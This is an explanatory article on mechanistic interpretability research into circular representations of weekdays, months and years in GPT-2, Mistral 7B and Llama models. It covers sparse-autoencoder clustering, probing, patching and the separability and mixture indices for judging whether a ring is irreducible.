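# Circular and periodic features in language models

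## What does it mean for a model to store the days of the week in a ring?

A circular feature is a pattern inside a language model in which the values of a repeating concept, such as the days of the week, lie in order around a closed loop. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute, look for structure in those lists. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) described rings of weekdays and months in OpenAI's GPT-2, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, three models whose weights anyone can download. The rings drew attention because much of the field had assumed that a model gives each concept a single straight direction, and because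 a ring seems well suited to calendar arithmetic.

### From words to points in a space

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently; Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's numbers at a time.

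Neither part overwrites the list. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each part reads from a running total and adds its own result back in:

activation after layer L = starting list for the token + everything that layers 1 to L have added

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Each activation is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map and three locate a point in a room, 4,096 numbers locate a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but the ordinary formulas for distance and angle still work in it.

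The word "Monday" gives a slightly different activation in every sentence, because attention mixes in the context, so researchers usually locate it by averaging its activations across sentences. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used templated sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" with each of the seven days in turn, and averaged the activations to get one central point per day. The days form a ring if these points follow the calendar around a closed loop, which need not be a perfect circle. Seven evenly spaced points would be 51.4 degrees apart, whereas the paper measured gaps of between 44 and 60 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B.

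### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a bridge. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual picture, in which each feature has a direction in activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation extends in that direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems assigned to whole words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

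That example makes the idea look somewhat more reliable than it is. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one. Later evidence from full language models supports the idea more strongly. The same survey cites a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified that direction, the model's output shifted towards the bridge.

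Generalised, the picture becomes the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues separate it into two parts. One part holds that every feature is one-dimensional, so that each occupies a single line. The other holds that an activation is a sparse sum of features, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are present at once:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature's direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the f's are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the same sum as x = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and the list z has at most K positive entries and zeros everywhere else.

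A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. A model can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Features interfere slightly when several are active together, so sparsity matters because it makes this less frequent.

As Engels and colleagues say, the weekday ring bears only on the claim that features are one-dimensional. The ring lies in a plane, and a vector in that plane can still add to the rest of the model's activation. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), accepted that his team's earlier definition had mixed up two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. He thought the second mattered far more, because most existing methods could handle two-dimensional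 features with little change, whereas researchers would have to revisit a great many settled questions if features did not add.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly the ring counts against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list the weekday and month rings among the counterexamples to its strong version, which says that *all* features are linear directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls an even more demanding version "almost certainly false", but grants that directions approximate many features well. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, are less convinced that rings count against the hypothesis. They trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in a passage. Each word was a one-dimensional feature, yet the networks still arranged the twelve months in a circle.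 This suggests that a ring can arise from one-dimensional features, so finding one does not by itself refute even the strong version.

### A week on a line, on a circle and in seven dimensions

Suppose a model represented the weekday along a single direction, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on up to Sunday at 6. Monday and Tuesday would be one unit apart, but Monday and Sunday, which are also neighbours, would be six units apart, further than any other pair. Starting the week on Sunday would only move the break to between Saturday and Sunday, because the days at the two ends of the line are always neighbours in the week.

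On a circle the trouble disappears. Number the days a = 0 to 6 from Monday and place each one at

circle(a) = (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7)

The angle 2πa/7 is the day's phase. A full turn is 2π, so each day advances the phase by a seventh of a turn, and after seven days it is back where it began; the period is 7. (For months, 12 replaces 7.) Three of the days come out as follows:

- Monday, a = 0: (cos 0°, sin 0°) = (1, 0)
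- Tuesday, a = 1: (cos 51.4°, sin 51.4°) = (0.623, 0.782)
- Sunday, a = 6: (cos 308.6°, sin 308.6°) = (0.623, −0.782)

The distance from Monday to Tuesday is √((1 − 0.623)² + 0.782²) = 0.868. The distance from Monday to Sunday is the same, since squaring removes the minus sign. Tuesday and Sunday, two days apart, share their first coordinate and differ by 1.564 in the other. In general, the distance between days k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7).

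A model could also give each weekday a direction perpendicular to the other six, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. This distinguishes the days, but all 21 pairs are the same distance apart, √2 or about 1.414. Swapping the labels on Tuesday and Friday changes none of these distances, so the arrangement doesn't encode the order of the days. Engels and colleagues mention dog breeds as a concept that such a code might suit.

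| Pair | Days apart | Distance on a line | Distance on a circle | Distance with perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0.868 | 1.414 |
| Monday, Sunday | 1 | 6 | 0.868 | 1.414 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 2 | 5 | 1.564 | 1.414 |
| Monday, Thursday | 3 | 3 | 1.950 | 1.414 |

A disadvantage of the circle is that the days' directions overlap. A later layer can test for Monday by measuring how far the activation extends in Monday's direction. On the circle, that measurement is 1 for Monday, 0.623 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.223 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.901 for Thursday and Friday. Monday still scores highest, but by less than 0.4, whereas perpendicular directions would give a margin of 1. The advantages are that the circle needs two dimensions instead of seven, and that "two days later" is the same 102.9-degree rotation from any starting day, whether from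 Monday to Wednesday or from Sunday to Tuesday.

An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold a circle in two of them and further differences between the days in others. Olah warned against treating variation outside the circle as noise, because the model may need that variation to tell neighbouring values apart.

### Three claims about the ring

Saying that a model "stores the week in a ring" can mean that its activations for the days form a ring, that later layers use a day's position on the ring, or that the model does calendar arithmetic by moving around the ring. Writers often conflate these claims, though each needs a different kind of evidence.

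**The activations form a ring.** This claim is about shape, and a researcher can check it without intervening on the model. The simplest tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along two of these directions gives a two-dimensional view of them. The largest variation can reflect something other than the weekday. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that named both an hour and a day, the first component mostly followed the hour, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third.

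A probe is a simple map that a researcher fits to predict some known label from an activation. In a circular probe the label is the point circle(a). Engels and colleagues reduced each activation to its top five principal components, to keep the probe from fitting accidents of the data, and then chose the matrix P that makes the total of

‖P · (reduced activation) − circle(a)‖²

over all prompts as small as possible. Anyone fitting a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as it can; researchers then inspect the texts that call up each direction. Since every dictionary entry is a single direction, an SAE tends to cover a ring with several related entries, and somebody has to group them before the ring comes into view.

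**Later layers use the position on the ring.** None of the tools above can establish this. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that a successful probe may pick up information the network never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding information there.

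Testing whether a model uses the ring requires changing the activation and watching the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a recipe for doing this with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Two days from Thursday is" and "Two days from Monday is". A researcher would run the first prompt and save the activation at "Thursday", then run the second with the saved activation in place of the one at "Monday". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the replaced activation carried the starting day. Replacing only the two dimensions of the ring tests the ring more specifically. The paper adds that a patch shows only the effect of what differs between the two prompts, and that activations sufficient to produce an answer may not be necessary for it, because another part of the network can hold the same information.

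Steering is similar to patching, but the researcher moves an activation along a chosen path and records the output along the way. On an exact circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has its midpoint 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any weekday, while the route along the circumference passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of route in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model's answers went through the days in order along the curved one. Engels and colleagues had already changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by resetting the position on the ring. The evidence that models use the ring is therefore fairly good, at least for these models and prompts.

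**The model calculates by moving around the ring.** Evidence for this claim has to come from the layer where the model combines the start item ("August") with the offset ("six months"). Showing that a change to the start item changes the answer is not enough. A model might take August from its ring, convert it to the number 8, add 6 to get 14, and only then convert 14 to February. Editing the ring at "August" would change that model's answers too, even though it doesn't calculate by rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works in roughly this way, with a ring at the start and end of the calculation and ordinary base-10 addition in between.

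GPT-2 is an even clearer example of a model that has the rings but does poorly at the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, when guessing a day at random would get about 7 right.

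## How were the rings found in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama?

Before Engels and colleagues' work, two results from 2023 had pointed to circular structure inside language models, one about the positions of words in a text and the other about numbers.

### Hints from 2023

GPT-2 stores 1,024 position vectors, one for each place a token can occupy in its input, and adds the matching vector to each token's starting list of numbers. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted the 768-dimensional position vectors of the smallest GPT-2 and found that they form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Three dimensions account for about 90% of their variation. Of the nine GPT-2 models compared, all but GPT-2 XL have a clear helix. The helix also explains patterns that others had noticed earlier, such as single coordinates that trace something close to a sine wave.

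A helix looks like a circle viewed along its axis, so this was already a kind of circular structure. But the position vectors are fixed parameters that are the same for every text, while a weekday ring has to come from the meaning of the words. Yedidia had no explanation for the helix, and wondered whether it arose simply because transformers can easily encode information in circular patterns.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) reported the result about numbers in *Successor Heads*. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in a layer's attention part, and a successor head is one that turns an item into the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". With a small SAE trained on the model Pythia-1.4B, they found directions that are active on numbers equal modulo 10, such as 4, 14 and 24. This showed that a model trained on ordinary text can contain a quantity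 with period 10.

Anthropic repeated part of this work in September 2024 on an 18-layer model. The model's best successor head gave the next item the top score for about 80% of the numbers, letters, days and months in the test. Given "1", the head promoted "2" most, but also "two", "second" and "February". Numbers and months therefore seem to share some representation of order, though these experiments did not require that order to be circular.

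### Why a sparse autoencoder covers a circle with many directions

Engels and colleagues looked for rings with sparse autoencoders, and their method relies on a peculiarity in how an SAE deals with a circle. Write d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on for the dictionary directions and z₁, z₂, z₃ for their strengths in an activation x, none of which can be negative. Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

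‖x − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (how many of the z's are not zero)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many directions at once, with λ setting the balance. (In practice a smoother penalty replaces the count, because gradient-based training can't work with a quantity that jumps from one whole number to the next.)

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular directions span the plane, but since the strengths can't be negative, their sums reach only the quarter of the plane between them. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with just two directions on such a circle, it learned a constant offset that moved the whole circle into that quarter, and then used both directions on every point. An SAE with ten directions needed no offset. Its directions spread around the circle, and only some were active on any one point.

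The penalty makes the extra directions worthwhile. With four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the point at 30° takes 0.866 of the first and 0.5 of the second, so two strengths are non-zero. If the dictionary also has a direction at 30°, that direction alone can represent the point. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on the same kind of circle and found that each direction was active on its own arc, which they call tiling. The total loss kept falling slightly as they added directions, and stopped falling only after there were dozens.

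A circle looks the same from every angle, so no set of directions is the natural one, and two training runs can cover it with different directions. Either way, the ring is spread across separate dictionary entries.

### The search, step by step

The method puts such scattered directions back together. Engels and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at one layer.
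2. Group its dictionary directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
3. Take one group, run the SAE on a large set of activations, and rebuild each activation from that group alone, with every other strength set to zero. Skip any activation on which the whole group is silent.
4. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and examine the plots.

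The activation at "Monday" carries information about the sentence, the topic and the grammar as well as the day, and PCA on the raw activations of ordinary text would mostly pick up that other information. Step 3 removes most of it, because rebuilding from one group discards whatever the other directions represent.

Step 2 groups directions through chains of neighbours, so Monday and Thursday end up in the same cluster even though they point in nearly opposite directions on a circle. The version for Mistral 7B links each direction to its two most similar directions, cuts links with a similarity below 0.5, and treats each group that remains connected as a cluster. In an idealised week, with one direction per day evenly spaced on a flat circle, each day's two nearest directions are those of the days before and after it. Their similarity is cos 51.4° = 0.623, so those links survive. They connect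 all seven days into one cluster, including Monday and Thursday, whose own similarity is −0.901.

Engels and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data. They placed two circles in a ten-dimensional space, in planes at right angles, and drew each data point from either circle with equal probability. They used an SAE with 64 directions, and almost all of its active directions lined up with one plane or the other. Clustering separated the two sets of directions exactly, and reconstructing the data from each set recovered the original circles almost perfectly. The test was easy because the data contained only circles, the planes did not overlap, and the clustering algorithm was told to find two groups. It shows that the steps work together, but a toy test probably couldn't show more than that.

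### The searches in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained and released in 2024. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs on more than a billion tokens, for layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32, but reported clustering results only for layer 8.

| Model | Layer | SAE directions | Clusters | Inspected by eye | Rings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
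| GPT-2 small | 7 | about 25,000 | 1,000 | about 500 | weekdays, months, years of the twentieth century |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 65,536 | about 2,700 | about 2,000 | weekdays, months |

The researchers grouped the directions differently in the two searches. On GPT-2 they ran spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that divides a set into a number of groups chosen in advance, here 1,000. They had trouble running it on all 65,536 Mistral directions at once, so they devised the simpler method of links and cuts, which produced clusters of 2 to 1,000 directions.

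The cut-off affects the clusters, but it does not need to be exactly 0.5. A very low cut-off merges nearly all the directions into one cluster, and a very high one leaves each direction on its own. Engels and colleagues found a fairly broad range in between where the weekday cluster stays recognisable, and the number of neighbours per direction made little difference. These checks only test whether the method keeps recovering a known ring, and a different setting might reveal another one.

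In both GPT-2 and Mistral, the days and months appear in calendar order around the ring. Mistral's rings, unlike GPT-2's, also contain words other than day and month names. Tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" fall between December and January. A word's place on Mistral's rings therefore seems to depend on its meaning, not merely on its membership of a memorised list.

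The years of the twentieth century form a ring in GPT-2, even though 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900 the way Sunday leads back to Monday. A circular arrangement in a plot therefore doesn't prove that the concept is cyclical.

### A cone seen from above

The plots that show the rings most clearly usually use the second and third principal components and leave out the first. Engels and colleagues interpret the first as an intensity, meaning how strongly the cluster as a whole responds to a token. A simple formula gives the idea. Let θ be the phase of the day and s the intensity, and write the rebuilt activation as

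s × (h, cos θ, sin θ)

The number h is the part that all seven days share. If s varies a lot from token to token and h is large enough, the greatest variation is along the shared direction, so PCA puts that direction first and the cosine and sine second and third. Since s also multiplies the cosine and sine, a stronger response means a wider circle. Stacked, these circles form a cone with its tip at zero, and Engels and colleagues say that a cone is perhaps the better description of the whole structure.

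A plot of components 2 and 3 shows the cone as seen along its axis, where it looks like a ring. A plot of components 1 and 2 shows it from the side, so days on the front and back of the cone overlap. Anyone who plotted only the top two components, as is common, could easily have missed the ring.

### Llama 3 8B

Engels and colleagues found the month ring in Llama 3 8B using calendar questions rather than an SAE search. They wrote questions such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is" for all 144 combinations of twelve months and twelve offsets, and a similar set of 49 for weekdays. They then applied PCA to the activations at the starting month or weekday, "January" in this example. The months form a ring in the top two components, which is clear at layer 5. The same procedure gave a weekday ring in Mistral 7B, for instance at layer 30.

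Here the ring comes first rather than second, probably because every prompt follows the same template, so the intensity hardly varies while the month does. The offset also varies. The model has already read it by the time it reaches the month, and it accounts for much of the straight-line structure in the plots. The circular pattern is visible at many layers, but not all.

This is a weaker kind of discovery than the SAE search, because the researchers chose prompts that differed in little except the month and the offset, and they knew what shape they hoped to see. The clustering in GPT-2 and Mistral used no information about calendars. When Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's layer 8 activations on the weekday questions onto the plane from the SAE cluster, the days again formed a circle. So at least in Mistral, the ring from ordinary text and the ring from calendar questions appear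 to be the same. There is no equivalent check for Llama 3 8B, although patching experiments support the view that the model uses its ring.

### A closer look at GPT-2's calendar

Later work in 2024 examined layer 8 of GPT-2, one layer after the one originally searched, using a series of SAEs with 768 to 98,304 directions. The smallest SAE has a single weekday direction, which is active on all seven days. It lies near the average of the more specific directions, roughly where the axis of the cone would be. The largest SAE splits weekdays among ten directions, of which seven respond to one day each and three respond to every day. Directions for the same day are close together across SAEs of different sizes. Months split in much the same way.

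Years are messier. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few directions for individual years, and most year directions cover several years, either a span or a pattern such as the beginnings and ends of decades. PCA on the single-year directions alone separates only a few twenty-first-century years from the rest. When the multi-year directions are included, the years run in order around the plot.

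The angle in that plot also puts directions that aren't directly about dates in chronological order. A direction for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and a direction for Donald Trump comes after them. The order is rough, since "medieval" and "fascism" fall at about the same date. The arrangement looks more like a bent timeline than a cycle, which makes sense because years don't repeat.

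The same work also grouped the directions by reducing them to two dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP and then looking for dense patches. This method found a cluster of individual years but not the weekdays or months, and most of its clusters had no interpretable layout. Finding the weekday ring evidently depends a good deal on how the directions are grouped.

### How much depended on looking

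Engels and colleagues made about 2,500 sets of plots and judged them by eye. Anyone who looks at that many scatterplots will see some meaningless shapes, so the rings might be accidental.

The calendar order makes this unlikely. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 720 orders, or 360 if clockwise and anticlockwise count as the same, so random placement would produce the correct weekday order about once in 360 plots. There were thousands of clusters, but only those made up of weekdays could produce this order, and each offers just a few pairs of components to plot, so the number of chances is small. For the twelve months, the odds are about one in 20 million. The weekday and month rings also appeared in two models from different companies, with separately trained SAEs. All three GPT-2 rings ranked among the top 30 of the 1,000 clusters on the researchers' numerical scores for irreducibility.

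Engels and colleagues found only five rings in roughly 2,500 inspected clusters, all concerning time, and it is hard to know what the searches missed. About half of the GPT-2 clusters and a quarter of the Mistral clusters were not visually inspected, and each search covered a single layer. The researchers say they don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise some features, other features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find.

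The clustering may miss rings with few values. On a flat circle with n evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a similarity of cos(360°/n). That is 0.866 for twelve directions and 0.623 for seven, but 0.309 for five and 0 for four. With a cut-off of 0.5, the clustering would split a ring of four values, such as the points of the compass, into single directions if the SAE gave each value one direction. A shared component like the h in the cone formula raises all the similarities and could keep such a ring in one cluster, but a ring may not have one.

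Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that similarity between directions may not be enough to find a curved feature. In their experiments, SAEs often split such a feature between directions that work together across the whole shape and directions that each cover one patch. They propose grouping directions by when they are active. Two directions that cover different parts of the same ring may never be active on the same token, so being active together less often than chance would predict is evidence that they belong together. They report that this method recovered both known shapes and new ones.

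*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead groups directions by the low-dimensional space they share. Directions for Monday and Thursday would then be grouped together without a chain of intermediate days to link them. The paper's search kept only clusters spanning three or more dimensions, so it would exclude a flat ring but could keep a cone.

The published SAEs seem to use several directions to represent structures of few dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered the GPT-2 and Mistral 7B dictionaries again and counted how many dimensions it takes to capture 80% of the variance in each cluster of more than three directions. The median cluster had 2.18 directions per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. This is what one would expect if tiling were common, but the 80% threshold raises the ratio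 by leaving out minor dimensions.

A ring could also be missing from the dictionary, and then no grouping method would recover it. Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE may keep adding directions to a few common curved features instead of learning rarer ones. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features. They could not establish whether real SAEs behave like this. One of their results suggests the problem may be limited, because extra directions soon brought little further benefit when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. Points on the weekday cone vary in both ways, and the largest GPT-2 SAE used only ten of its 98,304 directions on the days of the week.

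## Is the ring irreducibly two-dimensional?

Plotting any two quantities against each other gives a two-dimensional picture. If a model had one direction for how polite a text is and another for how technical it is, a plot of the two would fill a plane, but the model would still have two separate one-dimensional features. A ring might also be a combination of simpler features, so Engels and colleagues defined a feature as irreducible if it doesn't break down in this way.

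"Two-dimensional" here refers to the space the ring occupies, even though a single number, the phase, is enough to locate a day on the ring.

### Separable features and mixtures

A feature produces a cloud of points over many texts. After any rotation and shift of the axes, the points' coordinates can be divided into two parts, a and b. (In a plane, each part is a single coordinate.) The feature is defined as reducible if some rotation and shift makes the cloud either separable or a mixture.

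In a separable feature the two parts are statistically independent, so the probability of a pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities:

p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b)

The standard example is the latitude and longitude of a place. Every place has both, but knowing one does little to help you guess the other, so Engels and colleagues doubt that the pair should count as one feature. Real towns are not spread evenly over the globe, so the two would be only approximately independent.

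In a mixture, the points fall into two groups that never overlap, and one of the groups has fewer dimensions than the whole. In a plane, some of the points lie exactly on a line and the rest lie off it. Dog breeds are the usual example. If each breed has its own direction, a token that names a poodle has a positive value in the poodle direction and zero in the terrier direction, and the reverse holds for a terrier. The breeds are then a set of one-dimensional features, only one of which is active at a time, even though together they look like a single feature of many dimensions.

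Correlation alone does not make a feature irreducible, because the axes can be rotated. For example, two correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution form an oval cloud, and rotating the axes to line up with the oval's length and breadth makes the two coordinates independent.

No rotation makes the two coordinates independent for seven evenly spaced days. If they were independent, every value of a would occur with every value of b, and the points would form a complete rectangular grid. Seven is prime, so that grid would have to be a single row, but the days don't lie on a line. A ring of four evenly spaced values is separable. Its points are the corners of a square, so if the axes are parallel to the sides, each coordinate takes one of two values regardless of the other. By this definition, a perfect ring of four equally common seasons would be two yes-or-no features.

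### Seven exact points are a mixture

The mixture test is more awkward for the weekday ring because, strictly speaking, it makes a perfect heptagon of days reducible. If the days sit at seven exact points, each with probability 1/7, a line through Monday and Tuesday can be made the line b = 0 by rotating and shifting the axes. That line holds 2/7 of the probability and the other five days lie off it, so the feature is a mixture. A circle that the points fill evenly is not reducible, because a line crosses it at two points at most, which together have probability zero. This argument follows from the definition and is not a finding of the paper.

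Noise has the opposite effect because it spreads out each day's activations, so no line passes exactly through a sizeable share of the points. The strict test would then classify almost any real cloud, including the one for dog breeds, as "not a mixture". Because the test rejects too much when the points are exact and too little when they are noisy, the rings have to be judged by two less strict scores.

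### The separability index

The first score measures how far a feature is from being separable:

S = the smallest value of I(a; b) over all rotations

I(a; b) = the sum over all a and b of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

I is the mutual information between a and b, the number of bits that knowing a gives about b. It is zero when the two are independent, so a high S means that a and b stay dependent under even the best rotation. To estimate S in a plane, Engels and colleagues rescaled the points to a standard size and tried 1,000 angles. At each angle they estimated I by counting the points in each cell of a 40 by 40 grid, and they took the lowest value as S.

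For seven exact points, most rotations give each day a distinct value of a and of b. Either coordinate then identifies the day, so the mutual information is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The minimum, 1.95 bits, is still far from zero. It occurs when one axis lines up with a day, so that the other six days form pairs with the same coordinate along that axis. For an exact, evenly filled circle, the formula gives infinity because a determines b up to its sign. The grid makes the estimate finite, so the score also depends on the cell size.

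### The ε-mixture index

The second score replaces the line in the mixture test with a thin strip, and finds the largest share of points that such a strip can hold:

M = the largest value, over all v and c, of P(|v·f + c| < ε × √E[(v·f + c)²])

Here f is a point of the feature, v is a direction in its space and c is a shift. Together v and c fix a line, and v·f + c measures how far the point is from it. E means the average, so the square root is the typical distance of all the points from the line. With ε = 0.1, the score M is the share of points whose distance from the line is less than a tenth of the typical distance, and a high M suggests a mixture.

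*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this research, gives an example in which 60% of the tokens use only the first of two perpendicular directions and 40% use only the second. If v points along the second direction, 60% of the points have a value of zero along it, so the score is about 0.60.

An evenly filled circle of radius 1 takes a little more work. The typical distance of its points from a line that passes m from the centre is √(½ + m²). A line through the centre has a typical distance of 0.707, so the strip extends 0.071 on either side, and it holds only 4.5% of the circle. The strip holds more near the edge, where the circle runs almost parallel to it. The best line is 0.887 from the centre. Its strip extends 0.113 on either side, so its outer border just touches the circle and its inner border is 0.773 from the centre. The strip covers every phase within 39.4 degrees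 of the point of contact:

2 × 39.4 / 360 = 21.9%

For seven exact points, a line through any two days gives a score of 2/7, or 28.6%, however thin the strip. A third day does not fit at ε = 0.1, because the narrowest strip that holds three days is 0.377 wide and the strip near the edge is only about 0.23 wide. Three days would fit once ε reached about 0.175, which would raise the score to 43%.

The same formula gives scores for other arrangements. These scores are calculations from the definitions, not results from the paper, and they assume that every value is equally common.

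| Arrangement | Strict verdict | M at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled circle | irreducible | 21.9% |
| Twelve exact points on a circle | mixture | 25.0% |
| Seven exact points on a circle | mixture | 28.6% |
| Four exact points on a circle | separable, and also a mixture | 50.0% |
| Seven perpendicular directions | mixture | 85.7% |

In the last row, six of the seven days have a value of exactly zero in Monday's direction, and the index easily distinguishes that arrangement from a ring. It is much worse at distinguishing a continuous circle from seven points arranged in a circle, because those scores differ by less than seven percentage points and noise in real activations would make the difference even harder to detect. A low mixture score is therefore good evidence against dog-breed-style coding but weak evidence that the ring is continuous.

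### How the GPT-2 rings scored

Engels and colleagues checked the scores on four synthetic features, and the two clearest cases came out as expected. One feature had 64% of its points in the best strip, and they judged it a likely mixture. Another had 18% and high mutual information, and they judged it irreducible. The other two had 8% and 26% of their points in the best strip and less than 0.5 bits of mutual information each, so they considered both likely to be separable. They also took the 26% as a sign of a mixture, although the same feature is described as irreducible in one of the paper's headings. With 18% counting as low and 26% as high, even a perfect circle would be close to the boundary if these tests used ε = 0.1, so the scores are better for comparing features than for giving a yes-or-no verdict on each one.

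The researchers then scored all 1,000 clusters of SAE directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Most clusters look reducible. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, separability (S) was mostly below 0.2 and the mixture index (M) mostly above 0.4. The three rings stood out on both measures. When the researchers ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M), the weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

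The months' rank depends on the ranking method. When the researchers instead sorted the clusters by each score separately and used the smaller of each cluster's two positions, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. That is still in the top 11%, but anyone viewing the plots in that order would look at 104 others first.

Each cluster's score is also an average over up to four planes, formed by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. The weekday ring is visible only in the plane of components 2 and 3, so the published ranks describe the whole cluster rather than the ring alone.

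A high score doesn't show that a cluster is a ring. The top eleven clusters include the weekdays, but also one labelled "such" and one labelled "B". Any curve that bends through a plane can score well, because knowing one coordinate then tells you a lot about the other. This may be why the years scored so well even though they aren't cyclical.

The two indices therefore suggest only that the GPT-2 rings are much harder to split than a typical cluster. The ranking covers just GPT-2 small. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the case for treating the ring as a unit depends more on experiments that edit it.

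### A definition based on what the model does

Both scores describe the shape of a cloud of points, but a model might not use that shape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and that relaxing them leaves "a possibly subjective 'degree' of reducibility". In an appendix, they give an alternative definition based on computation.

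Take a set of prompts and a rule h that reads the answer from the model's output, such as the weekday with the highest score. Let M now stand for all the layers after the one under study, and let x and x′ be the activations from two prompts. A projection P, which picks out some of the dimensions, defines a representation space if

h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

for every pair of prompts. In other words, copying only those dimensions from the second prompt into the first always produces the second prompt's answer. The space is minimal if no space with fewer dimensions does the same. It is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, that the later layers can process separately:

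h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

Under this definition, a ring might need both its dimensions. For example, suppose the later layers read the day from the phase, and a researcher wants to change Friday, at (−0.901, −0.434), into Tuesday, at (0.623, 0.782). Copying only the first coordinate gives (0.623, −0.434), whose phase of about −35 degrees is closest to Sunday's. Copying along any single axis fails for some pairs of days, and the choice of axis determines which pairs.

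Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because the computational one requires a particular set of prompts, which would rule out an open-ended search. When they moved Mistral 7B's activation to different points in the plane, the angle determined the answer, which suggests that the model uses both coordinates together. But the experiments also replaced everything outside the plane with its average, in case other parts of the activation also encoded the day. The computational definition requires the rest of the activation to stay unchanged, so these experiments don't show that the ring is a representation space in the full sense.

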